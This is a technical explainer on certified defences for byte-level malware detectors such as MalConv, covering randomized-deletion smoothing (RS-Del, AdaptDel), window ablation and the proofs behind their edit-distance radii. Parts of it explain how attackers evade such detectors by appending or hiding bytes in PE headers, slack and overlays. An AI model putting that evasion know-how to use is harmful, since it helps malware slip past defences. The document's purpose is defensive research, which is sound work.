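# Deletion and chunk-ablation smoothing certificates for byte-level malware detectors

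## What does a byte-level malware detector read, and what would it mean to certify it?

Malware detection is the task of deciding whether a program is malicious. Traditional antivirus products match files against signatures, which are hand-written rules that each identify a small family of known malware. These rules usually miss a new program even when it does the same things as an old one. Detectors based on machine learning are meant to generalise further. Some run the program in an instrumented environment and record its behaviour, but this takes a lot of computing resources, and malware can detect such an environment and act differently inside it. Others use static analysis, which inspects the file without running it. Commercial static models rely heavily on features designed by specialists, such as the list of system functions a program imports. A byte-level detector instead takes the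 raw bytes of the executable as input, and a neural network learns during training which patterns matter.

Like other neural networks, such detectors can be fooled by a small, well-chosen edit, which flips the verdict from malicious to benign while the program goes on working. Certified defences prove that, for a given file, no edit within a stated limit changes the verdict. Byte-level detectors have two families of these defences. Randomized deletion classifies many copies of the file with most of the bytes missing, and certifies the verdict against a number of single-byte edits. Window ablation classifies separate blocks of the file, takes a vote, and certifies the verdict against edits within a run of consecutive bytes.

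### The Windows executable

Most of this work concerns Windows programs, which come in the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file consists of headers followed by blocks of content. The operating system's loader uses the headers to find the blocks when it copies the program into memory.

*Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) describes the parts in file order. The file opens with a DOS header and a DOS stub, which are kept for compatibility with older Microsoft systems. The stub only prints a message that the program cannot run in DOS mode. The DOS header is 64 bytes long, according to OSDev Wiki, and a modern loader needs only six of them: the two-byte signature "MZ" and a four-byte pointer to the PE header. The PE header records the target processor and the attributes of the file. Next comes the "optional" header, which is compulsory for programs. It holds what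 the loader needs to place the program in memory, including pointers to structures such as the import table. The section table then gives each section's name, its position in the file, its address in memory and whether it is readable, writable or executable. The sections themselves make up the rest of the file, with machine code in .text, initialised data in .data and constants in .rdata.

Each section must start at a multiple of the file alignment, a number set in the optional header. If the alignment is 512 bytes and a program has 1,300 bytes of code, the code section occupies 1,536 bytes on disk, and the last 236 are padding, known as the slack between sections. Any extra bytes after the last section form the overlay. The section table has no entry for the overlay, so the loader doesn't load it into memory. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via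 (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) notes that malware authors have long used the overlay to hide code or data.

Some bytes in a program file can change without affecting its behaviour. On a modern system, 58 of the 64 bytes in the DOS header do nothing, and neither do the slack or most overlays. Because the headers locate everything by pointers, an attacker can also put the file's contents, or the functions inside the code section, in almost any order and then correct the pointers. An attacker can therefore change a good deal of the file, but only in particular places, because altering a single byte elsewhere may break the program.

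### MalConv, step by step

The base classifier in most of the work on certification is MalConv, a convolutional network that Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*. Newer byte-level detectors use Transformers, but *Bytes to Threats* (2026) still presents MalConv as the starting point of the field.

The first layer is an embedding, which replaces each byte with a list of eight numbers that the network learns in training. Feeding in the byte's value directly, from 0 to 255, would imply that 116 resembles 117 more than it resembles 9, but bytes with close values don't necessarily have similar meanings. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, 116 means "jump if equal" and 117 means "jump if not equal", while in a text string they are the letters t and u.

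The second layer is a gated convolution. A convolutional filter is a set of learned weights that responds strongly wherever a certain pattern occurs. MalConv has 128 filters, each 500 bytes wide, and they advance 500 bytes at a time, so a file of 2,000,000 bytes falls into 4,000 stretches that do not overlap. A second bank of 128 filters covers the same stretches and acts as a gate: a sigmoid function squeezes its output to between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies the two. Writing $a_c(t)$ and $b_c(t)$ for the outputs of the two banks for filter $c$ on stretch $t$, the response is

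$$h_c(t) = a_c(t)\cdot\sigma(b_c(t)).$$

Global max pooling then keeps one number per filter, its strongest response anywhere in the file:

$$m_c = \max_t h_c(t).$$

Fully connected layers turn the 128 values $m_c$ into a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 usually counts as malicious.

Taking the maximum suits the format because it makes a pattern's position irrelevant, which helps when the contents can be in any order, and because it preserves evidence that occurs only once. An average over 4,000 stretches would dilute such evidence, and average pooling did worse in tests by Raff and colleagues. They also tried training on isolated pieces of 500 to 10,000 bytes. Those models reached accuracies of up to 95%, but often only 65–80% on new files. Much of a malicious program is ordinary code, and labelling every piece "malicious" led the network to memorise its training data. Window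 ablation has to work from isolated pieces despite this problem.

With 400,000 training files, MalConv reached a balanced accuracy (which gives the benign and malicious classes equal weight) of 88.1% on one test set and 89.6% on another. Training on about 2 million files raised these to 94.0% and 90.9%. Later papers report figures near 98% for the same architecture on their own data. Neither accuracies nor certified results can be compared directly across papers, because datasets and labelling procedures differ too much.

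MalConv has a fixed input limit of about 2 MB because training it takes so much memory. Training stores the convolution's output for the whole length of every file, which requires 128 GB of GPU memory for a batch of 256 files, according to Raff, Fleshman and colleagues (2021) in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection*. MalConv pads files shorter than the limit and ignores everything past it in longer ones. Some executables exceed 100 MB, and an attacker can evade the detector by placing the malicious payload after the first 2 MB. The 2021 paper removed the limit with a pooling method whose memory use does not grow with file length, but certified detectors have mostly kept a cap. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DRSM*, pad or cut every file to 2 MB, and Gibert and colleagues restrict their experiments to files of at most 1 MB.

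### Why a few added bytes can sway the score

Each verdict is computed from the highest response to each of the 128 filters. These responses come from at most 128 stretches of the file, which total at most 64,000 bytes, or 3.2% of a 2 MB file. The other stretches matter only in that their responses were lower. Raff and colleagues traced the stretches with the highest responses in 224 files and found that 58–61% of them lay in the PE header.

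Suppose one filter responds to a pattern common in legitimate installers, and its strongest response in a malicious file is 0.3. An attacker appends 500 bytes that produce a response of 2.0. The filter's pooled value rises from 0.3 to 2.0, just as it would if the pattern were in the middle of the program's code, and the final layers count it as evidence that the file is benign. The same 500 bytes can raise the pooled values of many filters, since each filter keeps its own maximum. The evidence of malice remains because the program's original bytes still produce their old responses, but the appended bytes only have to outweigh that evidence in the final layers. Demetrio and colleagues make the general point that the location of the added content is irrelevant as long as its activation overwhelms that of the actual program.

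### Certificates and smoothed classifiers

A defence that stops current attacks may fail against new ones. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) notes that attackers had defeated six of the nine defences accepted at one 2018 machine-learning conference months before the conference took place. This record is the main reason to ask for a proof.

A certificate is a guarantee about one file. If $f$ is the detector, $x$ the file and $\mathcal{N}(x)$ the set of all files that an attacker could reach from $x$ within the budget, the certificate states that

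$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in \mathcal{N}(x).$$

The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the detector and has unlimited computing power. It also covers edits that would break the program, which an attacker has no reason to make, so a detector may well be more robust to real attacks than its certificates indicate.

Huang and colleagues calculate that checking every file in $\mathcal{N}(x)$ by brute force would take more than $10^{308}$ queries to the detector for a budget of 128 single-byte edits. A proof must therefore rely on how the detector reaches its verdict, and smoothing is designed to make that possible. A smoothed classifier derives many reduced copies or windows from the file, has the base classifier label each of these instead of the whole file, and returns the label with the most votes.

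The argument for robustness then rests on the share of votes. Suppose the base classifier labels 90% of the reduced copies malicious, and one can prove that no change within the budget moves that share by more than 30 percentage points. After any such change, it still labels at least 60% malicious, so the verdict stays the same. This reasoning does not depend on the base classifier's weights, so it applies to MalConv as it would to any other network. However, the base classifier has to cope with reduced input, so in practice developers train it on reduced copies from the start.

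The idea comes from image classification. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out in 2019, makes its reduced copies by adding random Gaussian noise to every pixel of an image. There are too many possible noisy copies to try them all, so the method samples some, and the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

A smoothed classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test files that it classifies correctly (Saha and colleagues call this standard accuracy). Its certified accuracy at a given budget is the share of test files that it both classifies correctly and certifies at that budget.

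Suppose a detector classifies nine of ten test files correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. Seven of those nine files have certificates of at least 100 bytes, and the other two have certificates of 40 bytes. The tenth file is malware that the detector calls benign, with a certificate of 150 bytes. Certified accuracy is 90% at 40 bytes and 70% at 100 bytes, where the two files with shorter certificates no longer count. The tenth file never counts, because proving that a wrong verdict is stable doesn't help a defender. These figures are lower bounds on accuracy under attack. An attacker who can change up to 100 bytes in each file cannot push accuracy on these ten files below 70%, though the two files with 40-byte certificates might still be classified correctly.

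### Two budgets for changes to a file

Certificates for images usually measure the budget by the numeric size of the change. Every pixel may shift slightly in brightness, as long as the total shift stays below a limit. This measure requires a fixed number of positions and values for which a small numeric difference is meaningful. Executables meet neither condition, because attackers can change the file's length by inserting and appending content, and a small difference between byte values has no consistent meaning, as the example of the two jump instructions shows.

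Counting the positions at which two files differ (the Hamming distance) gets rid of the numeric problem but not of the positional one. Consider the five bytes

10 20 30 40 50

and insert FF at the front while dropping the last byte:

FF 10 20 30 40

All five positions now differ, although four of the five original bytes remain in their original order. Similarly, one insertion near the start of a million-byte file can change almost every later position. It also moves every later boundary between MalConv's 500-byte stretches.

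Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, avoids this problem. It is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into the other. In the example above it is 2, one insertion and one deletion, whatever the file's length. RS-Del, the randomized-deletion method of Huang and colleagues, certifies robustness measured by edit distance, and a file's certified radius is the largest edit distance its certificate covers. However, appending 5,000 bytes counts as 5,000 edits, even though it is one simple operation for the attacker.

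The second budget counts the bytes in a single unbroken run, anywhere in the file, where the attacker may write anything. It also has a precursor in work on images. Levine and Feizi (2020) studied patch attacks, in which the attacker fully controls one small region of a picture, like a sticker on a road sign. Their derandomized smoothing classifies many small parts of an image separately and counts the votes. A patch can touch only a limited number of those parts. There are few enough parts to try them all, so the method needs no sampling and its guarantee is exact. Saha and colleagues and Gibert and colleagues both adapted it to executables, replacing the patch with a run of bytes and the parts of the image with windows of the file.

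Neither budget contains the other. Overwriting 4,000 consecutive bytes fits a contiguous budget of 4,000 bytes but can have an edit distance as high as 4,000, far beyond a certified radius of 128. Changing the first and last bytes of a 100,000-byte file has an edit distance of 2, but the shortest run that covers both changes is the whole file.

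## How does deleting bytes at random yield an edit-distance guarantee?

RS-Del produces its reduced copies by deletion alone. For each byte of the file it makes an independent random choice: with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, the deletion rate, the byte goes, and otherwise it stays. The surviving bytes close up in their original order. If a file starts with the eight bytes

4D 5A 90 00 03 00 00 00

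and only the second, fourth and fifth of them survive, the copy starts with 5A 00 03. Nothing in the copy marks where the missing bytes were. Such a copy is a remainder of the file.

Huang and colleagues tested high deletion rates, including 99.5%, which leaves a remainder of about 5,000 bytes from a 1,000,000-byte file. RS-Del randomly chooses which bytes to delete again for each remainder it draws from the same file.

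### Why a deleted edit cannot matter

Suppose an attacker overwrites $r$ bytes of a malicious file, and we delete each byte position independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, using the same random choices for the original and altered files. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, this removes all $r$ altered positions. The remaining bytes are then identical, so the base classifier must give both files the same label. Otherwise, at least one altered byte survives and the labels may differ. The share of malicious votes can therefore fall by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$.

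At a deletion rate of 99.5%, one overwritten byte can move the vote by at most 0.5 percentage points, 10 bytes by 4.9 points and 100 bytes by 39.4 points. If 90% of the original file's remainders are classified as malicious, at least 50.6% still are after any 100 substitutions, so the majority vote doesn't change. RS-Del needs such a high deletion rate because at 90%, 10 substitutions could move the vote by 65 points.

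Deleting bytes at random also protects against insertions and substitutions, because the noise only has to make neighbouring files produce statistically similar copies. Huang and colleagues call it a misconception that the noise has to match the attacker's operations. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) add in *AdaptDel* that files within a given edit distance can differ in length, so the noise has to be able to change the length. Deletion does this by reducing different files to the same shorter sequence.

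### Training on remainders

Huang and colleagues train MalConv on the bytes that remain in each training file after random deletion. They use the same deletion rate as in the finished detector and redo the random selection each time a file is reused.

Deletion departs from the random scheme only during training, when at least 500 bytes of every file must survive to make training more stable. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, files shorter than about 100,000 bytes would otherwise often fall below that minimum. At the same rate, the 500 bytes spanned by a MalConv filter come from a stretch of roughly 100,000 bytes in the original file, so they hardly ever contain a complete machine instruction.

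Training influences how accurate the base classifier is and how strongly its votes agree. It has no bearing on whether the certificates are valid.

### The vote and its thresholds

Let $p_1(x)$ be the probability that the base classifier labels a random remainder of the file $x$ malicious, and $p_0(x)=1-p_1(x)$ the probability that it labels one benign. RS-Del has a decision threshold $\eta_y$ for each label $y$ and returns the label for which $p_y(x)-\eta_y$ is larger, so it can use rules other than simple majority. When the two thresholds add up to 1, RS-Del labels the file malicious if $p_1(x)$ exceeds $\eta_1$.

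Two quantities determine the certificate. The confidence $\mu$ is the value of $p_y(x)$ for the label $y$ that the smoothed classifier returns. The other quantity, $\nu$, is the share of votes at which that label is still safe. With two labels,

$$\nu=\frac{1+\eta_y-\eta_{y'}}{2},$$

where $y'$ is the other label. Equal thresholds give $\nu=\tfrac12$, and thresholds that add up to 1 give $\nu=\eta_y$. A developer who sets $\eta_1=0.1$ has the detector call a file malicious once more than 10% of its remainders look malicious. Malicious verdicts then have a lot of room before they flip, while a benign verdict needs 90% of the votes and has very little. That may be a reasonable trade, since most published attacks disguise malware as benign software and not the reverse.

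These thresholds apply to the vote. Developers can separately tune the base classifier's threshold, the score above which it labels a single remainder malicious. Huang and colleagues set it so that the smoothed classifier wrongly flags about 0.5% of benign files.

### Why the exact worst case is out of reach

A certificate of radius $r$ requires that every file $\bar x$ within edit distance $r$ of $x$ keeps enough votes:

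$$\min_{\bar x\,:\,\text{dist}(x,\bar x)\le r} p_y(\bar x)\;\ge\;\nu.$$

A brute-force search at radius 128 would take at least $10^{308}$ queries. That is about $255^{128}$, the number of ways to overwrite 128 particular positions with other values, and it leaves out other choices of positions and all insertions and deletions. Computing even a single vote exactly is infeasible, because a file of $n$ bytes has $2^n$ deletion patterns, which is about $10^{301}$ for 1,000 bytes.

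Randomized smoothing for images uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing, to avoid the search. For a given altered image, one ranks all possible noisy copies by how much more likely they are to come from the original than from the altered version. Among the base classifiers consistent with the observed $\mu$, the most damaging one votes for $y$ on the copies at the top of this ranking and against $y$ on the rest. Its vote on the altered image is the exact worst case, which a simple formula gives when the noise is Gaussian.

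Deletion has no such formula, because many different deletions can leave the same remainder. For example, 1,000 zero bytes of padding can be reduced to five in about 8 trillion ways, since any five may remain. The likelihood of a remainder is the sum over all the ways to reach it, and the number of ways differs from file to file. *AdaptDel* gives this as the reason one cannot rank the possible remainders by likelihood. RS-Del needs a bound that does not use this ranking.

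### The longest common subsequence

Huang and colleagues compare $x$ and $\bar x$ through their longest common subsequence $z^\star$, the longest sequence of bytes that deletions can produce from both files. For the earlier example of 10 20 30 40 50 and its altered version FF 10 20 30 40, $z^\star$ is 10 20 30 40. Each file has one byte outside $z^\star$, 50 in the original and FF in the altered version.

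Each way of deleting bytes from $x$ that removes everything outside $z^\star$ corresponds to the way of deleting bytes from $\bar x$ that also removes everything outside $z^\star$ and keeps the same part of $z^\star$. For example, deleting 20 and 50 from the original file leaves 10 30 40, as does deleting FF and 20 from the altered file. The base classifier therefore gives both results the same label.

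The partners need not be equally likely. A deletion that keeps $k$ of $n$ bytes has probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,n-k}(1-p_{\text{del}})^k$. Partners keep the same number of bytes, so their probabilities differ only through the number of bytes they remove, and that difference is the difference in file length. In the example the lengths are equal and so are the probabilities. If the attacker had inserted FF without dropping the last byte, the altered file would have one more byte to lose, and each of its deletions would be less likely than its partner by a factor of $p_{\text{del}}$. This is Lemma 4 in the paper: the contribution of a deletion to the vote on $\bar x$ equals the contribution of its partner to the vote on $x$, multiplied by

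$$p_{\text{del}}^{\,|\bar x|-|x|},$$

where $|x|$ is the length of $x$ in bytes.

The bound follows by splitting the votes. Let $A$ be the part of $\mu$ that comes from paired deletions of $x$, and $B$ the part that comes from all its other deletions, so that $\mu=A+B$. The paired deletions are those in which all $|x|-|z^\star|$ bytes outside the common subsequence disappear, and together they have probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,|x|-|z^\star|}$. The other deletions have the rest of the probability. Even if the base classifier answered $y$ on every one of them, $B$ could not exceed $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,|x|-|z^\star|}$. Hence

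$$A\;\ge\;\mu-1+p_{\text{del}}^{\,|x|-|z^\star|}.$$

On the side of $\bar x$, the paired deletions contribute $A$ times the factor from Lemma 4. The other deletions of $\bar x$ contribute an unknown amount, but it cannot be negative, so the proof drops it. What is left is Theorem 5:

$$p_y(\bar x)\;\ge\;p_{\text{del}}^{\,|\bar x|-|x|}\left(\mu-1+p_{\text{del}}^{\,|x|-|z^\star|}\right).$$

(Readers who follow the proof in the paper's appendix will meet a minus sign before the last power in one intermediate line. It should be a plus.)

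For the two five-byte files, the theorem gives a lower bound of $\mu-1+p_{\text{del}}$ on the vote. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the vote can therefore fall by at most half a percentage point. The argument does not depend on a byte's position, so one insertion near the front of a long file weakens the guarantee no more than one at the end.

### From the bound to a radius

The theorem gives a bound for one altered file. A certificate has to cover every file within the edit budget, so the next step is to find the combination of edits that lowers the bound most.

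Suppose the attacker inserts $i$ bytes, deletes $d$ and substitutes $s$, with $i+d+s=r$. The file grows by $i-d$ bytes. The deletions and substitutions remove $d+s$ of the original bytes, and all the others survive in order, so at most $d+s$ bytes of $x$ lie outside the longest common subsequence. The bound becomes

$$p_y(\bar x)\;\ge\;p_{\text{del}}^{\,i-d}\left(\mu-1+p_{\text{del}}^{\,d+s}\right).$$

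As long as the expression in brackets is positive, swapping a substitution for an insertion or a deletion never makes the result smaller. This fits with what a substitution does: it takes away an original byte and puts in a foreign one, and edit distance charges for it only once. The worst case is therefore $r$ substitutions, for which the confidence is at least

$$\mu-1+p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}.$$

This is the same result as the simple argument about overwritten bytes at the start, but it now holds for every mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. Requiring it to be at least $\nu$ and solving for $r$ gives the certified radius for Levenshtein distance:

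$$r^\star=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1+\nu-\mu)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor.$$

If $p_{\text{del}}=0.995$, $\mu=0.9$ and $\nu=0.5$, the verdict is safe as long as $0.995^r$ is at least 0.6. This value is 0.6027 at 101 edits and 0.5997 at 102, so the certified radius is 101 bytes.

The certified radius is larger when the attacker can use fewer types of edit. If the attacker can only insert bytes, random deletion removes all $r$ inserted bytes with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. The remaining bytes are then a random subsequence of the original file, which the base classifier labels $y$ with probability $\mu$. The vote for $y$ is therefore at least $\mu\,p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, which stays above one half for up to 117 insertions.

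Deletions alone are the least dangerous edits because they add no new bytes. Every remainder of the shortened file is also a possible remainder of the original, so the base classifier's answer to it already counts towards $\mu$. In the example, 10% of the votes on the original go against $y$. In the worst case, all of these opposing votes come from remainders that lack the $r$ bytes the attacker deletes. When $r = 321$, such remainders make up 20% of the total, so the opposing votes would account for half of them. For larger $r$, the opposing votes could form a majority on the shortened file.

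| What the attacker may do | Vote for $y$ after $r$ edits is at least | Certified radius (before rounding down) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute, with or without inserting or deleting | $\mu-1+p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ | $\log(1+\nu-\mu)/\log p_{\text{del}}$ | 101 bytes |
| Insert, with or without deleting | $\mu\,p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$ | $\log(\nu/\mu)/\log p_{\text{del}}$ | 117 bytes |
| Delete only | $1-(1-\mu)\,p_{\text{del}}^{-r}$ | $\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\nu}/\log p_{\text{del}}$ | 321 bytes |

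The certified radius depends largely on the deletion rate. With the same confidence and threshold, the Levenshtein radius is 50 bytes at a rate of 99% and 510 at 99.9%. It is roughly inversely proportional to the share of bytes kept. The formula doesn't include file length, though later work lets the deletion rate rise with length. Confidence will fall, however, if too few bytes remain for the base classifier to classify the file reliably.

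The certified radius also has an upper limit that no improvement in the base classifier can raise. Even a unanimous vote ($\mu=1$) certifies at most $\log\nu/\log p_{\text{del}}$, which is 138 bytes at a deletion rate of 99.5% and a simple majority. Setting $\eta_1=0.1$ raises the limit to 459 bytes for malicious verdicts and lowers it to 21 bytes for benign ones.

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to text classification with more than two classes. It uses the same pairing of deletions to bound how much the runner-up's vote can rise, so the radius depends on the gap between the votes for the top two classes. For two classes and a simple majority, the radius reduces to the Levenshtein formula above.

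### Which way the edits run

Anyone who checks the table against the RS-Del paper will find the formula that gives 321 in the entry for insertions and the one that gives 117 in the entry for deletions. This is a matter of direction. Huang and colleagues count the edits that turn the neighbouring file $\bar x$ into the certified file $x$. Their Corollary 6 accordingly rests on the relation

$$|x|-|\bar x|=n_{\text{ins}}-n_{\text{del}}.$$

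If $x$ is the original program and $\bar x$ is the attacker's version, these edits turn the altered file back into the original. An "insertion" therefore restores a byte that the attacker deleted, and the entry for insertions describes an attacker who deletes bytes. *AdaptDel*, by four of the same authors, counts edits from the original to the altered file, so $|\bar x|=|x|+n_{\text{ins}}-n_{\text{del}}$ and its labels match what the attacker does.

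The older convention has a sensible reading, which *CERT-ED* explains for text. The certified input is the one the classifier receives, which an attacker may have altered, and the neighbour is the unseen original. Suppose a detector receives a file and finds a confidence of 0.9. If an attacker made that file by inserting up to 321 bytes into some original, the original would have received the same verdict. Both radii are correct, but 321 applies when $\mu$ comes from the altered file and 117 when it comes from the original. Certified accuracy uses unaltered test files, so the relevant radius against an attacker who only inserts is 117, and using the paper's entry instead would overstate the protection almost threefold. The general Levenshtein radius is the same in both directions.

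### Deleting whole instructions

The proof also holds for units other than bytes. Huang and colleagues test a version that first runs the file through Ghidra, a disassembler, which translates machine code into readable instructions. Instructions vary in how many bytes they take up. In the paper's example, 85 is one instruction, 139 236 is the next, and 131 236 92 is a third. This version deletes or keeps each instruction as a whole, but still treats bytes outside any instruction, such as those in the header, individually.

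If each chunk is one instruction, the base classifier never receives half an instruction, and the certified radius counts chunks. A chunk can hold several bytes, so a radius of 101 chunks can cover more than 101 changed bytes. Comparing this radius with a byte-level one is not entirely straightforward, because instructions on ordinary PCs have no fixed boundaries and one changed byte can alter how the disassembler divides up the bytes that follow. A single-byte edit may therefore count as several chunk edits.

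### How much the bound gives away

Theorem 5 is valid for every base classifier, but it isn't tight, so the true worst case can be better than the bound. The proof pessimistically assumes that all unpaired deletions of the original file may produce votes for $y$ and all those of the altered file may produce votes against it. But paired and unpaired deletions can leave the same remainder, which a real base classifier would have to label the same way each time.

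In extreme cases, the bound can be much larger than the greatest possible loss. If a file consists of 1,000 zero bytes and the attacker inserts one more, every remainder contains only zeros. The base classifier can then distinguish remainders only by their length, and the lengths follow almost the same distribution before and after the insertion. With a deletion rate of 99.5% and a confidence of 0.9, no base classifier could lose more than about 0.0004 of the vote. The bound for one insertion allows for a loss of 0.0045, about ten times as much. Real programs are less uniform, but they contain long stretches of padding and many repeated values.

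Huang and colleagues say that it is unclear how to derive a certificate that is both tight and practical to compute. They offer indirect evidence that the loss is small by comparing their bound with the one for randomized ablation, another method by Levine and Feizi, which replaces a fixed share of the bytes with a "missing" marker instead of closing the gaps. Ablation certifies substitutions only, and its bound is provably the best possible for its kind of noise when only the confidence is known. For the same rate and confidence, the RS-Del bound is at least as good. For a 10,000-byte file with 100 substitutions and a rate of 99.5%, the bound is $\mu-1+0.604$ for ablation and $\mu-1+0.606$ for deletion. This is only a hint that the loss is small, because a tight bound for one kind of noise does not determine the best possible bound for another. The comparison also doesn't cover insertions,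 where the example with the zeros shows the loss most clearly.

### Certifying from a sample

The formulas require $\mu$, which nobody can compute exactly. RS-Del therefore estimates it from random remainders. The procedure for one file is as follows.

1. Draw 1,000 remainders, let the base classifier label them, and choose the label $\hat y$ that wins the vote after allowing for the thresholds.
2. Draw 4,000 new remainders and count how many receive the label $\hat y$.
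3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound $\underline{\mu}$, a value that the true confidence exceeds with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Huang and colleagues set $\alpha=0.05$.
4. If $\underline{\mu}$ is below $\nu$, abstain. Otherwise return $\hat y$ together with the radius that the formula gives when $\underline{\mu}$ takes the place of $\mu$.

The second sample has to be new because the winning label may have led partly by chance in the first, and reusing those votes would bias the confidence bound. The second sample is also larger because more votes give a tighter bound, and so a larger radius. If the base classifier labels 3,600 of the 4,000 remainders malicious, the observed share is 0.9 but the lower bound is about 0.892, which reduces the radius in the earlier example from 101 bytes to 99. With 900 out of 1,000, the radius would be 96. If all 4,000 agree, the lower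 bound is 0.99925 and the radius is 137, one byte below the maximum. The whole procedure takes 5,000 runs of the base classifier.

A certificate from this procedure "holds with probability $1-\alpha$" over the defender's random draw. With $\alpha = 0.05$, if the defender repeated the procedure many times on the same file, at most 5% of the runs would overestimate the confidence and might therefore report too large a radius. This does not mean that 5% of attacks succeed. Whenever $\underline{\mu}$ is below the true confidence, the certificate covers every edit within the radius, including the attacker's best choice. The 5% applies to each file separately, so the estimate could be too high for about 500 of 10,000 certified files.

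The guarantee also applies to the ideal vote over all possible remainders, whereas a working detector uses only a sample of them. Suppose an attacker makes 101 edits to the file whose confidence is 0.9 and lowers the malicious vote to the bound of 50.3%. The ideal verdict is still malicious, but a sample of 1,000 remainders would show a benign majority about 42% of the time. In nearly all of those cases, the second sample would fail to confirm the benign label and RS-Del would abstain, so the user's safety depends on what happens to files without a verdict.

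*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) criticises RS-Del because its certificates are probabilistic and apply to the smoothed classifier instead of the original network. The paper's alternative, LipsLev, limits how much each edit can change the output of the network itself, which gives a deterministic radius from a single run without sampling. However, it works only for convolutional networks. The LipsLev paper finds that RS-Del significantly lowers clean accuracy, while *AdaptDel* describes the deterministic approach as having significantly lower accuracy and smaller guarantees than smoothing. Both judgements come from work on text, so they may not hold for executables.

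## Should short and long files lose the same share of their bytes?

At a fixed deletion rate of 99.5%, a 10,000-byte program keeps about 50 bytes and a 2,000,000-byte program about 10,000. Fifty bytes fill a tenth of one MalConv filter. RS-Del leaves at least 500 bytes in every training file, so the base classifier is never trained on remainders this short. The long program might still be recognisable after losing many more of its bytes. Yet both files have the same maximum radius, 138 bytes under a simple majority, which is 1.4% of the short file and 0.007% of the long one.

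### Short and long texts

Text classification provides the clearest evidence that length matters. In *CERT-ED* (2024), Huang and colleagues adapted randomized deletion from malware to text by deleting words instead of bytes. Their base classifier is RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on texts with words missing. They tested seven deletion rates on five English datasets. Average text length ranges from 38 words in AG-News, a news topic classification dataset, to 385 in SatNews, a satirical news detection dataset.

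| Deletion rate | AG-News: clean accuracy | AG-News: median radius | SatNews: clean accuracy | SatNews: median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.3% | 2 words | 95.6% | 2 words |
| 90% | 91.7% | 3 words | 93.2% | 5 words |
| 95% | 87.8% | 3 words | 92.1% | 8 words |
| 99% | 25.1% | 0 words | 85.8% | 16 words |

At 99% deletion, the average AG-News text keeps less than half a word, and accuracy drops to the level of guessing among four topics. The average SatNews text keeps about four words, enough for a median radius of 16 words. Raising the deletion rate from 90% to 95% lowers accuracy on AG-News by four points without increasing the median radius. On SatNews, the same change lowers accuracy by one point and increases the median radius by three words.

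Length isn't the only factor, though. The film reviews in IMDB and the emails in SpamAssassin both average about 230 words, but accuracy at 99% deletion is 68% on the reviews and 84% on the emails. Huang and colleagues point out that the sentiment of a text can depend on a single adjective.

Sorting news by topic also takes more than two labels, so the radius depends on the gap between the top two. If $\mu_1$ is a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote and $\mu_2$ an upper bound on the runner-up's, the certified radius is

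$$r^\star=\left\lfloor\frac{\log\left(1-\tfrac12(\mu_1-\mu_2)\right)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor.$$

At a deletion rate of 95%, a winner with 60% of the votes has a radius of 5 words if the runner-up has 10%, but only 2 if the runner-up has the remaining 40%.

### A rate that depends on length

Huang and colleagues presented AdaptDel at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It replaces the constant $p_{\text{del}}$ with a rate that depends on the length $n$ of the input:

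$$\psi(n)=\max\left(p_{\text{lb}},\;p\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\right).$$

Huang and colleagues set $p=1$ in their experiments, so long inputs keep $k$ words on average, however long they are. The floor $p_{\text{lb}}$ keeps the rate for short inputs high enough for a nonzero certified radius. They choose $k$ so that an input of average length gets exactly the floor rate. Every shorter input gets that rate too, so the tested version treats only inputs of above-average length differently from before.

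A variant, AdaptDel+, finds the deletion rate by search rather than by formula. It sorts the training texts into bins by length and searches each bin for the number of words to keep that gives the largest radius while certified accuracy stays above a set level.

### Why the earlier proof fails

RS-Del's proof pairs each deletion of the original file $x$ with a deletion of the altered file $\bar x$ that leaves the same remainder. It relies on the ratio between the two probabilities being the same for every pair. But an attacker who inserts a byte changes the file's length, and with it the deletion rate. Let $\psi$ be the rate for $x$ and $\bar\psi$ the rate for $\bar x$. For a pair that keeps $j$ bytes, the ratio is now

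$$\frac{\bar\psi^{\,|\bar x|-j}\,(1-\bar\psi)^j}{\psi^{\,|x|-j}\,(1-\psi)^j},$$

which depends on $j$. Suppose the rule keeps 500 bytes on average and the attacker inserts one byte into a 10,000-byte file. The rate rises from 95% to 95.0005%, and a remainder of 520 bytes becomes about 0.4% less likely relative to one of 480 bytes. The vote on the altered file therefore depends on which remainders the base classifier labelled $y$, while the confidence $\mu$ gives only their total probability.

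AdaptDel's bound takes the worst case. As in RS-Del, the paired deletions contribute at least

$$W=\mu-1+\psi^{\,|x|-|z^\star|}$$

to the vote on $x$, where $z^\star$ is the longest common subsequence. The task is to find votes that add up to $W$ for the original file but to as little as possible for the altered one. Huang and colleagues treat this as a knapsack problem, in which one picks items to reach a required weight at the lowest cost. Here a deletion's weight is its probability for $x$ and its cost is its probability for $\bar x$.

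The ratio of a deletion's probability under the altered file to its probability under the original depends only on how many bytes the deletion keeps, so deletions, unlike remainders, are easy to rank by this ratio. If the altered file has the higher deletion rate, long remainders lose the largest share of their probability, and in the worst case all votes for $y$ come from the longest ones. If the altered file has the lower rate, the worst case is that all votes for $y$ come from the shortest remainders.

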